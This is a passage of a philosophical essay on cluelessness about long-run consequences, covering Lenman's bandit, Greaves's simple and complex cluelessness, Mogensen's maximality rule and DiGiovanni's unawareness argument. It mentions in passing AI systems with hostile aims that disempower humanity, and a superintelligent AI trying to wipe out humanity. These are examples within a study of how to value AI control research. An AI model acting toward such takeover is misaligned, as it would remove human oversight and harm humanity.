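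Masrani also argued that there are infinitely many possible futures, so an expected value taken over them is undefined. Masrani quotes two replies in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*. Max Daniel called it absurd that such arguments would stop him from assigning probabilities to the number of guests at his Christmas party the next day. Elliott Thornley pointed out that there are also infinitely many ways to roll a die, because someone might shout "1!" or "2!" or any other number while it is in the air, but the chance of rolling a one is still one in six.

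Thornley's reply works because many histories can share one outcome, as in the example of the total that rises or falls by one. However a die rolls, it lands on one of six faces, and whatever people discover, the population in the year 3000 will either be above one billion or not. But we have a reason to treat the faces of a die as equally likely, and Daniel knows how many people he invited. Nobody has comparable grounds for assigning probabilities to the size of the population a thousand years from now.

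Some critics of Deutsch would assign a probability to the undiscovered ideas. A commenter in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, says that we can assign probability to "scientific insight that makes the question moot". This is coherent, but it leaves us without knowing what the insight would be or which of today's plans it would favour. How to decide without knowing this is a separate problem.

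Whether the resulting numbers mean anything depends partly on what a probability is. Many longtermists treat it as a degree of belief, and Mauricio, another of Masrani's critics, doubts that people can act on anything else. Someone on the forum proposed a test in which you can bet for or against a commercially viable fusion plant by 2030, at odds of 100 to 1 whichever side you take. If you prefer one side, you must have some view of how likely such a plant is. The person he was arguing with did prefer one side, but said that his preference was only a feeling and revealed nothing about the discoveries still needed. The bet shows that people have such beliefs but not that the beliefs are accurate, and nobody could settle a similar bet about the year 3000 within a lifetime.

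Deutsch accepts a probability only when it comes from a good explanation. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, a figure Ord calls rough but of the right order of magnitude. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* notes that this is also the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette, a comparison Deutsch thinks is mistaken. He accepts calculated odds for impacts by asteroids from the asteroid belt. His figure of one in 250,000 a year for a major impact gives a chance of about 0.4 per cent over a thousand years. Even this figure assumes that nobody learns to deflect asteroids.

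Deutsch thinks people can act without knowing the probability of success. His example in *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from his book, is John F. Kennedy's plan to reach the Moon, which required alloys that nobody had yet invented. No one could have calculated the chance of success in 1962, he writes, but people could reasonably expect the mission to succeed because they knew of no law of physics that ruled it out. The example favours his view because the mission succeeded. When Richard Nixon began a national campaign against cancer in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. No law of physics ruled that out either, but the cure did not arrive. Both projects also let people correct their mistakes within a few years, whereas the people who make a thousand-year plan will not live to correct theirs.

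Although Popper's argument therefore gives a reason to distrust precise probabilities for the distant future, it does not show that probabilities for the distant future are meaningless, which Masrani and Deutsch tend to suggest. One careful person might put the chance that some unknown discovery will defeat a plan at 5 per cent and another at 50 per cent, and neither could prove the other wrong. In the flood barrier example, an overlooked one-in-a-thousand chance was enough to reverse the verdict.

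## The view that we cannot tell which act is better in the long run

Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so whether an act is right depends partly on effects we cannot predict. The philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that this makes the theory untenable.

### Lenman's bandit

Lenman's best-known example takes place in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. A reader retold it in a letter to Reasonable Faith's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Evil* (2015). A bandit named Richard has killed everyone in a village except Angie, a pregnant woman he finds hiding in a house his men are about to burn. On a whim he spares her. Some eighty generations later, Adolf Hitler is one of her descendants. If only actual consequences count, it seems Richard should have killed her.

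Angie would have had other descendants besides Hitler. Anyone in Europe at that time whose line survived is probably an ancestor of nearly every European alive today. Richard's mercy therefore probably also contributed to the existence of many of Hitler's victims and of the soldiers who defeated him, and nobody could add up all these effects.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout from an ethics course, sets out the argument. Many important acts change who is born, and many trivial acts help to cause those important ones. The foreseeable effects of all these acts are "a drop in the ocean" compared with their total effects. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we have almost no idea whether most important acts are right. The Holocaust changed who was born on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist could not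 tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we can tell that he did, so on this argument consequentialism is false.

The last step is open to doubt. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the argument with scepticism about the external world. Philosophers can't prove that there is an external world, but few conclude that there isn't one. Similarly, consequences might determine what is right even if we can't find out what they are. This defends consequentialism but doesn't help a planner who still has to choose between acts.

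Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is any fact to know about what would have happened if we had acted differently. Suppose you help an old woman across the road instead of going to the pub. Hájek finds it laughable to insist that ticket number 17, or any other particular ticket, would have won the next lottery if you had gone to the pub. Conceiving a child is a kind of lottery too, so he thinks there is no truth about how the rest of history would have gone. One way he considers to rescue consequentialism is to replace actual consequences with probabilities, as most replies to Lenman do.

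### Do the unforeseen effects cancel out?

The unforeseen effects of an act may be as likely to be good as bad. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that such effects cancel out in expectation, but not necessarily in fact.

Suppose that helping the old woman does one unit of good and also has 10,000 independent unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add a unit of good or remove one. Their total will typically be about 80 units, positive or negative. The chance that helping turns out better than walking on is therefore only about 50.4 per cent. But the expected value of the unforeseen effects is zero, so the expected value of helping is still one unit. Someone who judges acts by their expected value should help.

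This reply needs a reason to treat good and bad effects as equally likely. The usual reason is the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that I am about to take a book of a single colour from my shelf, the principle seems to give red a probability of one half if you count two possibilities (red or not red), but one in ten if you count ten colours.

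Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on leads to one, and there is no reason to think the first more likely. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but thinks it clearly applies here. Rejecting it altogether would also undermine much of ordinary statistics, including the reasoning doctors use to interpret medical trials.

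The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks the reply does not need a principle of indifference. If someone objects that a child you could save might be an ancestor of a future Hitler, you can ask why that danger is greater if you save the child than if you don't. Until the objector gives a reason, the invisible effects favor neither choice, and the visible reason to save a life is decisive. Chappell also rejects the comparison with a drop in the ocean, because a life does not become less valuable when more lives are at stake. *The Cluelessness Objection* presents a similar reply in textbook form.

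Burch-Brown (2014) argues in *Clues for consequentialists* that we may have good statistical reason to believe that a pattern of action tends to have better consequences, even though we can't trace the consequences of any single act. This argument supports general habits such as helping people in danger, but offers less support to a thousand-year plan that nobody has tried.

I think these replies are enough in the case of Richard and Angie. He had no reason to think that sparing her was more likely to lead to a tyrant than killing her was, and he had an obvious reason to spare her. But the replies work only when we have no reason to expect the distant effects to favour one act over the other.

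### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the case of the old woman simple cluelessness. The unforeseen effects could be enormous, but we have no reason to expect them to be better if we help her than if we walk on. We face complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to expect one act to have substantially better unforeseen effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

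Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly, largely because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children may also change the size of the population, and even the direction of that change is hard to predict. Parents tend to have fewer children when fewer children die. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites several studies in which the drop in births offsets the lives saved and others in which it offsets them only partly. The studies use different methods, and Mogensen finds it difficult to draw firm conclusions from them.

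Even if demographers settled that question, a donor would still need to know whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on land and wildlife but also tend to produce more inventions. Donations may also have political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners pay for health services, governments of poor countries may feel less pressure to provide their own.

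A donor can't set these effects aside as she could in the case of the old woman. Every story about a dictator had an equally plausible opposite, but the arguments that the world has too many people aren't simply the reverse of the arguments that it has too few. Both sets of arguments are inconclusive, but that doesn't make each conclusion 50 per cent likely.

Complex cluelessness also differs from a tie, which a small improvement to either option would break. Greaves recalls Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not choose between two equally good bales of hay. It should have just picked one, and a carrot beside either bale would have given it a reason to prefer that bale. But one extra net does not settle the choice for a donor who does not know whether the later effects of bednets will save thousands of lives or cause thousands of deaths.

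Greaves acknowledges that everyday decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, have the same structure. Most people make them without much distress, so she wonders whether altruists worry too much. I think the comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who takes the wrong job usually finds out and can leave, while a donor today will never learn how her gift affected people in the year 3000.

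### Imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule

Imprecise probabilities are one way to describe the donor's beliefs. She uses a set of probabilities rather than a single number, because her evidence does not let her choose between them. Mogensen discusses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is one third, but the probability of drawing a black ball could be anything from zero to two thirds. Someone with imprecise probabilities keeps that whole range instead of choosing the middle.

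An act then has a range of expected values, so choosing the act with the highest expected value may not be possible. The maximality rule instead permits an act unless some other available act has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set.

Suppose a donor gives a probability of between 0.4 and 0.6 to the claim that population growth is good in the long run. For illustration, assume that her four options have these effects:

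- Bednets do 10 units of good now and increase the population, which later does 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm.
- Family planning does 5 units of good now and has the opposite effect on the population.
- Granting a sick child's wish does 1 unit of good now and nothing later.
- Burning the money does nothing.

If the probability that growth is good is 0.4, the expected value of bednets is

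$$10 + 0.4 \times 1{,}000 - 0.6 \times 1{,}000 = -190.$$

The other values follow in the same way.

| Act | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bednets | −190 | 10 | 210 |
| Family planning | 205 | 5 | −195 |
| Granting a wish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Burning the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximality rule forbids burning the money, because granting a wish is better in every column. It permits the other three acts. Granting a wish is never the best option, but no single alternative beats it in every column. Family planning does worse than granting a wish at 0.6, and bednets do worse at 0.4.

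### Mogensen's argument about charities

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between real charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the comparison is easy, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

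Mogensen replies that this is true only if all else is equal. He argues that long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If bednets change that risk even slightly, through their effects on population, technology or the environment, the change could outweigh all the lives they save directly, and nobody knows whether they would raise or lower the risk.

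He concludes that a reasonable set of probabilities will include some on which giving to Make-A-Wish does more good than giving to bednets. Under the maximality rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good therefore does not have to prefer either gift. She should regard the two as unranked rather than equally good.

Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that the rule would require anyone to fund work aimed directly at the far future, such as preventing extinction, because there is so little evidence that this work succeeds. If he is right, even a donor who accepts that the far future matters most does not have to change what she funds.

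He claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are true. He also admits that he can't prove that the set of probabilities must be wide enough for the argument to work. The width matters because if the donor's probabilities ran from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of from 0.4 to 0.6, bednets would beat the wish at every probability in the range. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible probabilities, and that a verdict should not depend on exactly where someone draws it.

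A stricter rule would permit only acts that are best on at least one probability in the set. In the table, it would forbid granting the wish. Mogensen considers this possibility but is unsure whether any real family planning programme has good enough evidence behind it to fill the role it has in the table. Even if one does, the stricter rule still permits both bednets and family planning, which in the example have opposite effects on population size.

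### Settling on a best guess

Many decision theorists would tell the donor to replace her set of probabilities with a single one. If her best guess is 0.5, bednets have the highest expected value and she should fund them. Greaves discusses this reply and accepts that it may be correct.

The philosopher Adam Elga uses a pair of bets to argue against representing uncertainty with a range of probabilities. The first bet pays $15 if it stays dry tomorrow and costs $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. Suppose that someone's probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Across that range, the expected value of the first bet falls from $12.50 to −$5, while the expected value of the second rises from −$7.50 to $10. The maximality rule therefore lets her refuse the first bet and then the second, even if she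 knew from the start that she would be offered both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because at least one of the bets would always have a positive expected value.

A defender of the maximality rule can say that the person choosing should judge the two refusals together, and that refusing both is irrational even though each refusal is permissible. As Mogensen notes, this means giving up the principle that a series of rational choices is itself rational, which is a real drawback.

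But Elga's bets do not determine which probability the donor should choose, and a very small difference may change her decision. At 0.49, the expected value of bednets is −10 and that of family planning is 25. At 0.50, the values are 10 and 5. No evidence about the next thousand years is precise enough to distinguish between these two probabilities. She could average several plausible probabilities, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

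*Should you go with your best guess?* argues that when considerations conflict, we may have no reason to prefer one way of weighing them to another, and should suspend judgement. I find this more convincing about what the donor should believe than about what she should do. She has to do something with her money, and a best guess lets her choose consistently, though it gives her no better grounds for thinking her choice will be good in the long run.

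### When unforeseen effects are systematic

To identify which acts raise the complex problem, Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, suggests looking at how an act causes its effects. He distinguishes sensitive from insensitive causation, a distinction that goes back to David Lewis. Pressing a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so the causation is insensitive. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a man named Max, but only if the traffic, his parents' movements and countless other details are exactly right, so the causation is sensitive. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to single out the help as the cause of Max's birth.

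On his account, cluelessness is usually simple when the unforeseen effects depend on such coincidences, and usually complex when we have reason to think that an act may have important effects across a wide range of circumstances. Bednets fit the second description because if lower child mortality changes how many children parents have, it probably does so in many villages and not just through one chance meeting.

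Cluelessness can be simple even when the outcome doesn't depend on coincidence. Friederich imagines Alice, who is hurrying to catch a boat and reaches a fork in the road with no signpost. Her choice of road will determine whether she catches the boat, and no coincidence is involved. But she has no reason to favour either road, so her cluelessness is simple.

Friederich also thinks Greaves's description of simple cluelessness is too strict. Helping the old woman makes it more likely that you will become her friend or fall in love with her son, so helping changes the probabilities of later events. He requires only that we have no reason to expect one act's unforeseen effects to be substantially better. This allows small differences, but it is hard to say what counts as small if Mogensen is right that a tiny change in the risk of extinction could outweigh everything else. *The Cluelessness Objection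 Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

Friederich argues that complex cluelessness poses no problem of principle for people trying to do good in the near term. His distinction gives them something to investigate, since researchers can measure a systematic effect by comparing many cases. Better studies could show how bednets affect family size, for example, which would narrow the donor's range of probabilities. But they would not show whether a larger population now is good for people a thousand years from now.

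Greaves has suggested instead that we choose acts mainly for their expected long-term effects. Friederich thinks this can make the problem worse, because serious attempts to shape the distant future are prone to backfire and their effects are hard to predict. For instance, someone who drafts a constitution to last a thousand years can't assume that its distant effects cancel out in expectation, because he designed it to have such effects. If he has misjudged what later generations will need, the clauses that protect the constitution from change will make it hard for them to correct his mistake.

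## Consequences that no one has thought of

The donor who could not decide between bednets and family planning could name the effect she was unsure about, population growth, and give a range of odds that it was good. Her table would not include an effect that nobody has thought of, and widening her range of odds would not account for it.

### Why expected value needs a complete list

To calculate an expected value, a planner needs a list of outcomes that do not overlap and that cover everything that could happen. As with the flood barrier, one missing outcome can reverse the answer even if her arithmetic is correct.

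A list of outcomes can also cover every possibility and still be too coarse to use. Suppose a planner lists two outcomes, "a world government forms by 2300" and "no world government forms by 2300", one of which must happen. A world government might be a tolerant federation, which she values at 100, or a tyranny, which she values at −100. If she puts the chance that it would be tolerant anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, its expected value is between −20 and 20, and she can't tell whether to promote it or prevent it. She could split the outcome into finer cases, but ten yes-or-no questions would already give her 1,024 of them, and each would still cover countless different histories.

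### What decision theorists do about the gaps

The simplest way to complete a list of possible outcomes is to add a catch-all, "anything I have not thought of". The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a catch-all hypothesis for scientific theories in 1970, and decision theorists use the same device for outcomes. But the planner still has to give the catch-all a probability and a value.

The barrier shows how much depends on that value. The original list favoured the barrier over the clinic by 50 lives. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance, whichever she builds, that something unlisted happens instead. The clinic then comes out ahead only if the barrier's unlisted outcomes are worse than the clinic's by an average of more than

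$$\frac{0.95 \times 50}{0.05} = 950 \text{ lives}.$$

An engineer with records of hundreds of barriers could judge whether that is likely, but nobody has such records for the next thousand years. A single town in the wrong place could account for 950 lives.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) asked how someone's beliefs should change once she discovers a gap. In ordinary learning, possibilities drop out. A gambler who hears that the ball has landed on red discards the other pockets and scales up the red ones. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones have to shrink to make room for it. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities keep their relative odds:

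$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}.$$

The gambler who learns that an American wheel has a 00 pocket should therefore keep treating the other 37 pockets as equally likely. The rule does not determine how much probability to give 00. He can set it at one in 38 from what he knows about wheels, but a planner who discovers a new kind of catastrophe has no similar knowledge to use. The rule also applies only after the discovery. In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to make discoveries, but the extended theory only represents their attitude to the unknown and does not determine what that attitude should be.

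The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that thinking of a new possibility should sometimes change the relative odds of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes it more likely that they are just good friends, relative to their having an affair, although you have learned nothing new about what happened that evening. A new possibility can therefore change how a planner should interpret the evidence she already has.

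In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson also think that we can reason about our own unawareness, because we learn which situations tend to surprise us. A traveller can't list the surprises she will meet in a foreign city, but she knows to expect more of them there than on her way to work. She may also know whether such surprises have usually been pleasant. Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2013) had proposed using this kind of induction to decide when to be cautious, and it gives the catch-all a value based on experience. But it doesn't determine which past cases to count. Someone introducing a new chemical might compare it with chlorofluorocarbons or with artificial fertiliser, and would reach very different conclusions depending on the choice. Someone planning a thousand years ahead has hardly any finished cases to use for comparison.

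### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that these gaps defeat a whole way of choosing. His target is impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He set out the argument in four essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. It has three premises:

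1. The normative premise: to justify an impartial preference for act A over act B, we need grounds to expect that idealised versions of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. We should neither invent a precise number nor force ourselves to make a best guess.
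3. The empirical premise: for any pair of acts, our understanding of the total consequences really is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism does not justify preferring any act to any other.

The first premise requires people only to have better grounds for expecting one answer from the idealised reasoner than another, not to know what it would say. DiGiovanni thinks the conclusion still leaves people with reasons to be honest and compassionate, since those reasons never depended on adding up consequences across the universe.

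The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives two reasons for it. One is that people think of the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they discover aren't a random sample. Someone eager to act will tend to notice reasons for acting, while someone afraid of blame will tend to notice the dangers. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of conscious computer programs realises that her campaign could help a hostile AI win public sympathy. She should probably become more pessimistic about the effects she hasn't yet discovered, but it's very hard to say by how much.

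His other reason is that the possibilities we do know about are coarse. Even if we divide the future into as many categories as we can handle, we would need to imagine particular histories within each category to assess its value, and we can imagine only a few.

### An interval in place of a single value

DiGiovanni replaces a single expected value with a range. The planner thinks of more specific versions of each coarse outcome, including the catch-all. One of his coarse outcomes is that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes over. The AI might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave 1 per cent of the universe to humans. If, for illustration, these are worth 0 and 10, and the evidence allows any weighting from 80:20 to 20:80, the value of the coarse outcome ranges from 2 to 8. Repeating this for every outcome gives each act a range of expected values. One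 act is better than another only if it does better under every weighting the evidence allows, which is the maximality rule from the donor's case.

He tries this out on AI control, research into getting useful work from AI systems safely even if they have hostile aims. He divides the future into four kinds. In Rogue, AIs that have disempowered humanity make their values permanent and spread through space. In Benevolent, relatively kind humans do so, and in Malevolent, relatively cruel ones. Other is the catch-all. The effect of the research is

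$$\Delta V = \sum_i \Delta p_i V_i,$$

where Δp is the change in the probability of each future and V is the value of that future. The four changes add up to zero. DiGiovanni works through three pairs of estimates, all within ranges he considers reasonable. In the table, each set of four figures follows the order Rogue, Benevolent, Malevolent, Other.

| What differs within the pair | Changes in probability (percentage points) | Values | Net effect |
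|---|---|---|---:|
| Benevolent is very good | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent is only slightly good | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| Research makes Rogue less likely | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Research makes Rogue more likely | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Probability moves from Rogue to Benevolent | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
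| Most of it moves to Other instead | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The first pair raises doubts about which outcome is better. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might reflect less than AIs would before fixing their values, or might cooperate less than AIs would. The remaining pairs raise doubts about whether the research has its intended effect. AI companies that adopt control measures might grow complacent, or the research might speed up a race that ends in a war with new weapons.

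The problem remains even for a reader who finds it absurd to rank rogue AIs above kind humans. With the probabilities in the first pair, the research has a positive net effect only if Benevolent is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of Rogue. This is because the research moves only half of Rogue's lost probability to Benevolent and most of the rest to Other, which has a value of zero in that pair.

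DiGiovanni admits that he made the numbers up and says that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the table shows only what follows from ranges that wide, not whether they are justified. Someone who has studied AI control closely might reasonably exclude some of the unfavourable rows, though they would have to defend doing so.

### Crucial considerations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he described a hiker who adjusts her course by compass and calculates how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. Then she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so her adjustments may have been taking her the wrong way.

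The bednets are a more realistic example. They save children, which is good. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition about DiGiovanni's argument, points out that the children who survive may eat meat for decades, so the nets could cause a great deal of animal suffering. More people also means less habitat for wild animals. If most wild animals have lives worth living, losing habitat is a further harm, but if their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, it could be a benefit large enough to make the nets good overall. Nobody knows which is true, or what further consequences would follow.

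A simple model shows how quickly such reversals can wear away confidence. Suppose that *n* considerations remain undiscovered and that each independently has a probability *q* of reversing whatever verdict we have reached by then. Today's verdict survives if the number of reversals is even, because two reversals cancel. Each consideration shrinks the verdict's lead over an even chance by a factor of 1 − 2*q*, so the probability that it survives is

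$$\frac{1 + (1-2q)^n}{2}.$$

If *q*, the chance that each further consideration reverses the verdict, is 0.1, the original verdict has a 90 per cent chance of still holding after one further consideration, 76 per cent after three and 55 per cent after ten. After twenty the chance is below 51 per cent, though it never falls below 50 per cent.

A critic could point out that an act facing ten such considerations still keeps about 11 per cent of its apparent expected value, if the stakes are the same whether the act finally turns out good or bad. That may be enough to justify an act that takes few resources. Gregory Lewis makes a similar point without the model. He argues that people do better than chance at hard geopolitical forecasts and use much the same kind of thinking to judge which acts tend to be better. DiGiovanni replies that the forecasting record is only weak evidence about such distant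 effects. He adds that our intuitions may reflect something other than the truth, such as which hypotheses happen to occur to us, and he sees no principled way to weigh these points against each other.

The model's figures depend heavily on the assumption that considerations are independent. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10 per cent chance of reversing the verdict. If they are independent, today's verdict survives with a probability of 55 per cent. If exactly one of them must be true, there will be one reversal and today's verdict is certain to be wrong. If they are either all true or all false, there will be ten reversals, which cancel out, or none, so today's verdict is certain to survive. An intermediate case arises when we don't know whether a subject is prone to reversals. If *q* is 0 for half of subjects and 0.2 for the other half, the average is still 0.1, but the verdict survives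 with a probability of 75 per cent.

Real considerations are related in ways like these. For example, several arguments about animals might all depend on which animals are conscious. Considerations also differ in size, and it takes a larger one to reverse a verdict with strong reasons behind it. Since nobody can count undiscovered considerations, anyone who uses the formula has to make up *n*.

### Do unconceived effects cancel out?

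Many critics reply that we have no idea whether the effects we haven't thought of are good or bad overall, so we should expect their net value to be zero. DiGiovanni cites versions of this reply from William MacAskill and Nate Soares. He answers that having no idea is different from having exactly balanced reasons on both sides. When we discover a new effect, we should also revise our beliefs about those still undiscovered, and this breaks the symmetry between good and bad.

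That answer is not enough by itself. An even bet on a coin toss has an expected value of zero before the toss, even though the toss will change that value. The answer is better if it refers to discoveries that people have already made, because these are evidence about the consequences still undiscovered. That evidence conflicts. Grant and Quiggin's induction might suggest that the unforeseen effects of new technologies are more often harmful than helpful. But people may notice objections to acting more readily than objections to doing nothing, in which case the undiscovered effects of acting would be better than the known ones suggest. It would be a coincidence if these two considerations were equally strong.

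Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, called this great news. If we have information about the direction of our errors, he wrote, we should correct our estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions, and that an ambiguous update is different from no update.

Cancelling works best when there is no evidence at all, as with the bandit who spared Angie. When the evidence conflicts, zero is only one of many possible best guesses, and a planner who uses it has already rejected the conceptual premise.

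### Is unawareness worse than ordinary uncertainty?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that a finer list of possible outcomes might change our decisions, but they don't think this is a reason not to act on the information we have. Better information about outcomes already on the list might also change our decisions, and nobody thinks we should therefore refuse to act. For outcomes missing from the list, they suggest adding a catch-all entry. They compare today's longtermists to would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because the value of science had not occurred to them.

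DiGiovanni thinks the analogy with missing information fails. Under ordinary uncertainty, such as about a die roll, we can describe exactly the outcomes we are trading off. An impartial altruist's coarse descriptions of outcomes leave out details she cares about, such as who suffers and how much, so her values do not give those descriptions a precise worth.

Greaves and MacAskill are right that a planner can't be at fault for overlooking what nobody could have known. But her present evidence includes the fact that her list of consequences has gaps. A medieval longtermist who noticed how often earlier generations had been wrong about what mattered would have had a reason to doubt his crusade, even if he could not say what was wrong with it. The catch-all for unlisted consequences records this doubt without giving it a value.

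The two sides also disagree about how much doubt there should be. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that every probability assignment in a reasonable set implies that work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly understate the chance that the work backfires.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Ordinary choices also have effects that no one has thought of. A commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, observed that similar arguments seem to apply to his own self-interest, but said he still wasn't going to wander blindly into the road outside his hotel.

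DiGiovanni answers that intuition deserves trust when we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A pedestrian has both when judging his own safety. Unawareness makes his estimates vague, but they still favour waiting over stepping in front of a lorry. DiGiovanni says that we lack such understanding when judging the good of the whole universe, and that our record there is a series of reversals.

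That explains why a selfish pedestrian should look both ways, but it is less satisfying about morality. DiGiovanni said in August 2026 that, from an impartial point of view, we are probably clueless at present about which of any two acts is better, which would include rescuing two drowning children instead of one. He can say that compassion favours saving two. But according to *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, one of the competition's judges remarked that any plausible moral view needs enough consequentialism to prefer saving two, and that we would like an account of how it does so without bringing cluelessness back in. DiGiovanni has not yet given a full account of this.

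*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story entered in a competition, is about where cluelessness begins. Its passengers consider a series of choices, each a little murkier than the one before. The first is whether to press a button that is guaranteed to make humanity vanish. The next is whether to stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to wipe out humanity, which is slightly less clear because people who survived the attempt might be better prepared for the next one. A much later choice is whether to try to persuade the American government to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously, which might only make the government readier to retaliate. Nobody on the train can say exactly at which choice preferring one option becomes arbitrary.

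A blurred boundary does not refute DiGiovanni, who agrees that better evidence could make some acts comparable. But it makes his third premise look like a strong claim, since the premise requires every real choice to fall on the incomparable side. A commenter replied that the clear cases are clear only because the story specifies their long-term consequences, which are not given for real buttons.

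### The critiques competition of 2026

The competition, held on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, offered up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that 76 essays were submitted and that the judges did not award the large prize. They saw promise in the three winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. This was hardly an independent test, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who had all worked on cluelessness before.

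*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, whose argument matches the judges' account of one of the winners, disputes the normative premise and argues that the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Suppose one option pays 40 for certain, a second pays 100 if a claim is true, and a third pays 100 if it is false. The probability of the claim could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither bet has a higher expected value than the certain 40 under every probability in that range, so the maximality rule ranks neither above it. But tossing a coin to choose between the two bets has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability. Anyone who accepts the rule must therefore prefer the coin toss to the certain 40, so at least one impartial preference is justified.

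This refutes the conclusion as DiGiovanni words it, but it is harder to turn into advice. The essay proposed ruling out acts such as a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish, because no amount of reflection could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that this does not make $5 worse than those amounts, and the author conceded that the test fails. Clifton also questioned how much it counts in an act's favour to be the best under a single probability, because the same act may be terrible under another.

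Magnus Vinding shared second place with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a matter of degree. One of his measures takes the midpoint of each act's interval and divides the difference between midpoints by the sum of the intervals' half-widths. In the donor's example, bednets run from −190 to 210 and family planning from −195 to 205, so the score in favour of bednets is

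$$\frac{10 - 5}{200 + 200} = 0.0125.$$

A score of 1 would mean that the intervals only just touch. The measure produces a slight preference, but moving the end of one interval by 10 would erase it. One judge objected that the boundaries of real intervals are too fuzzy for us to say whether one act is at all preferable.

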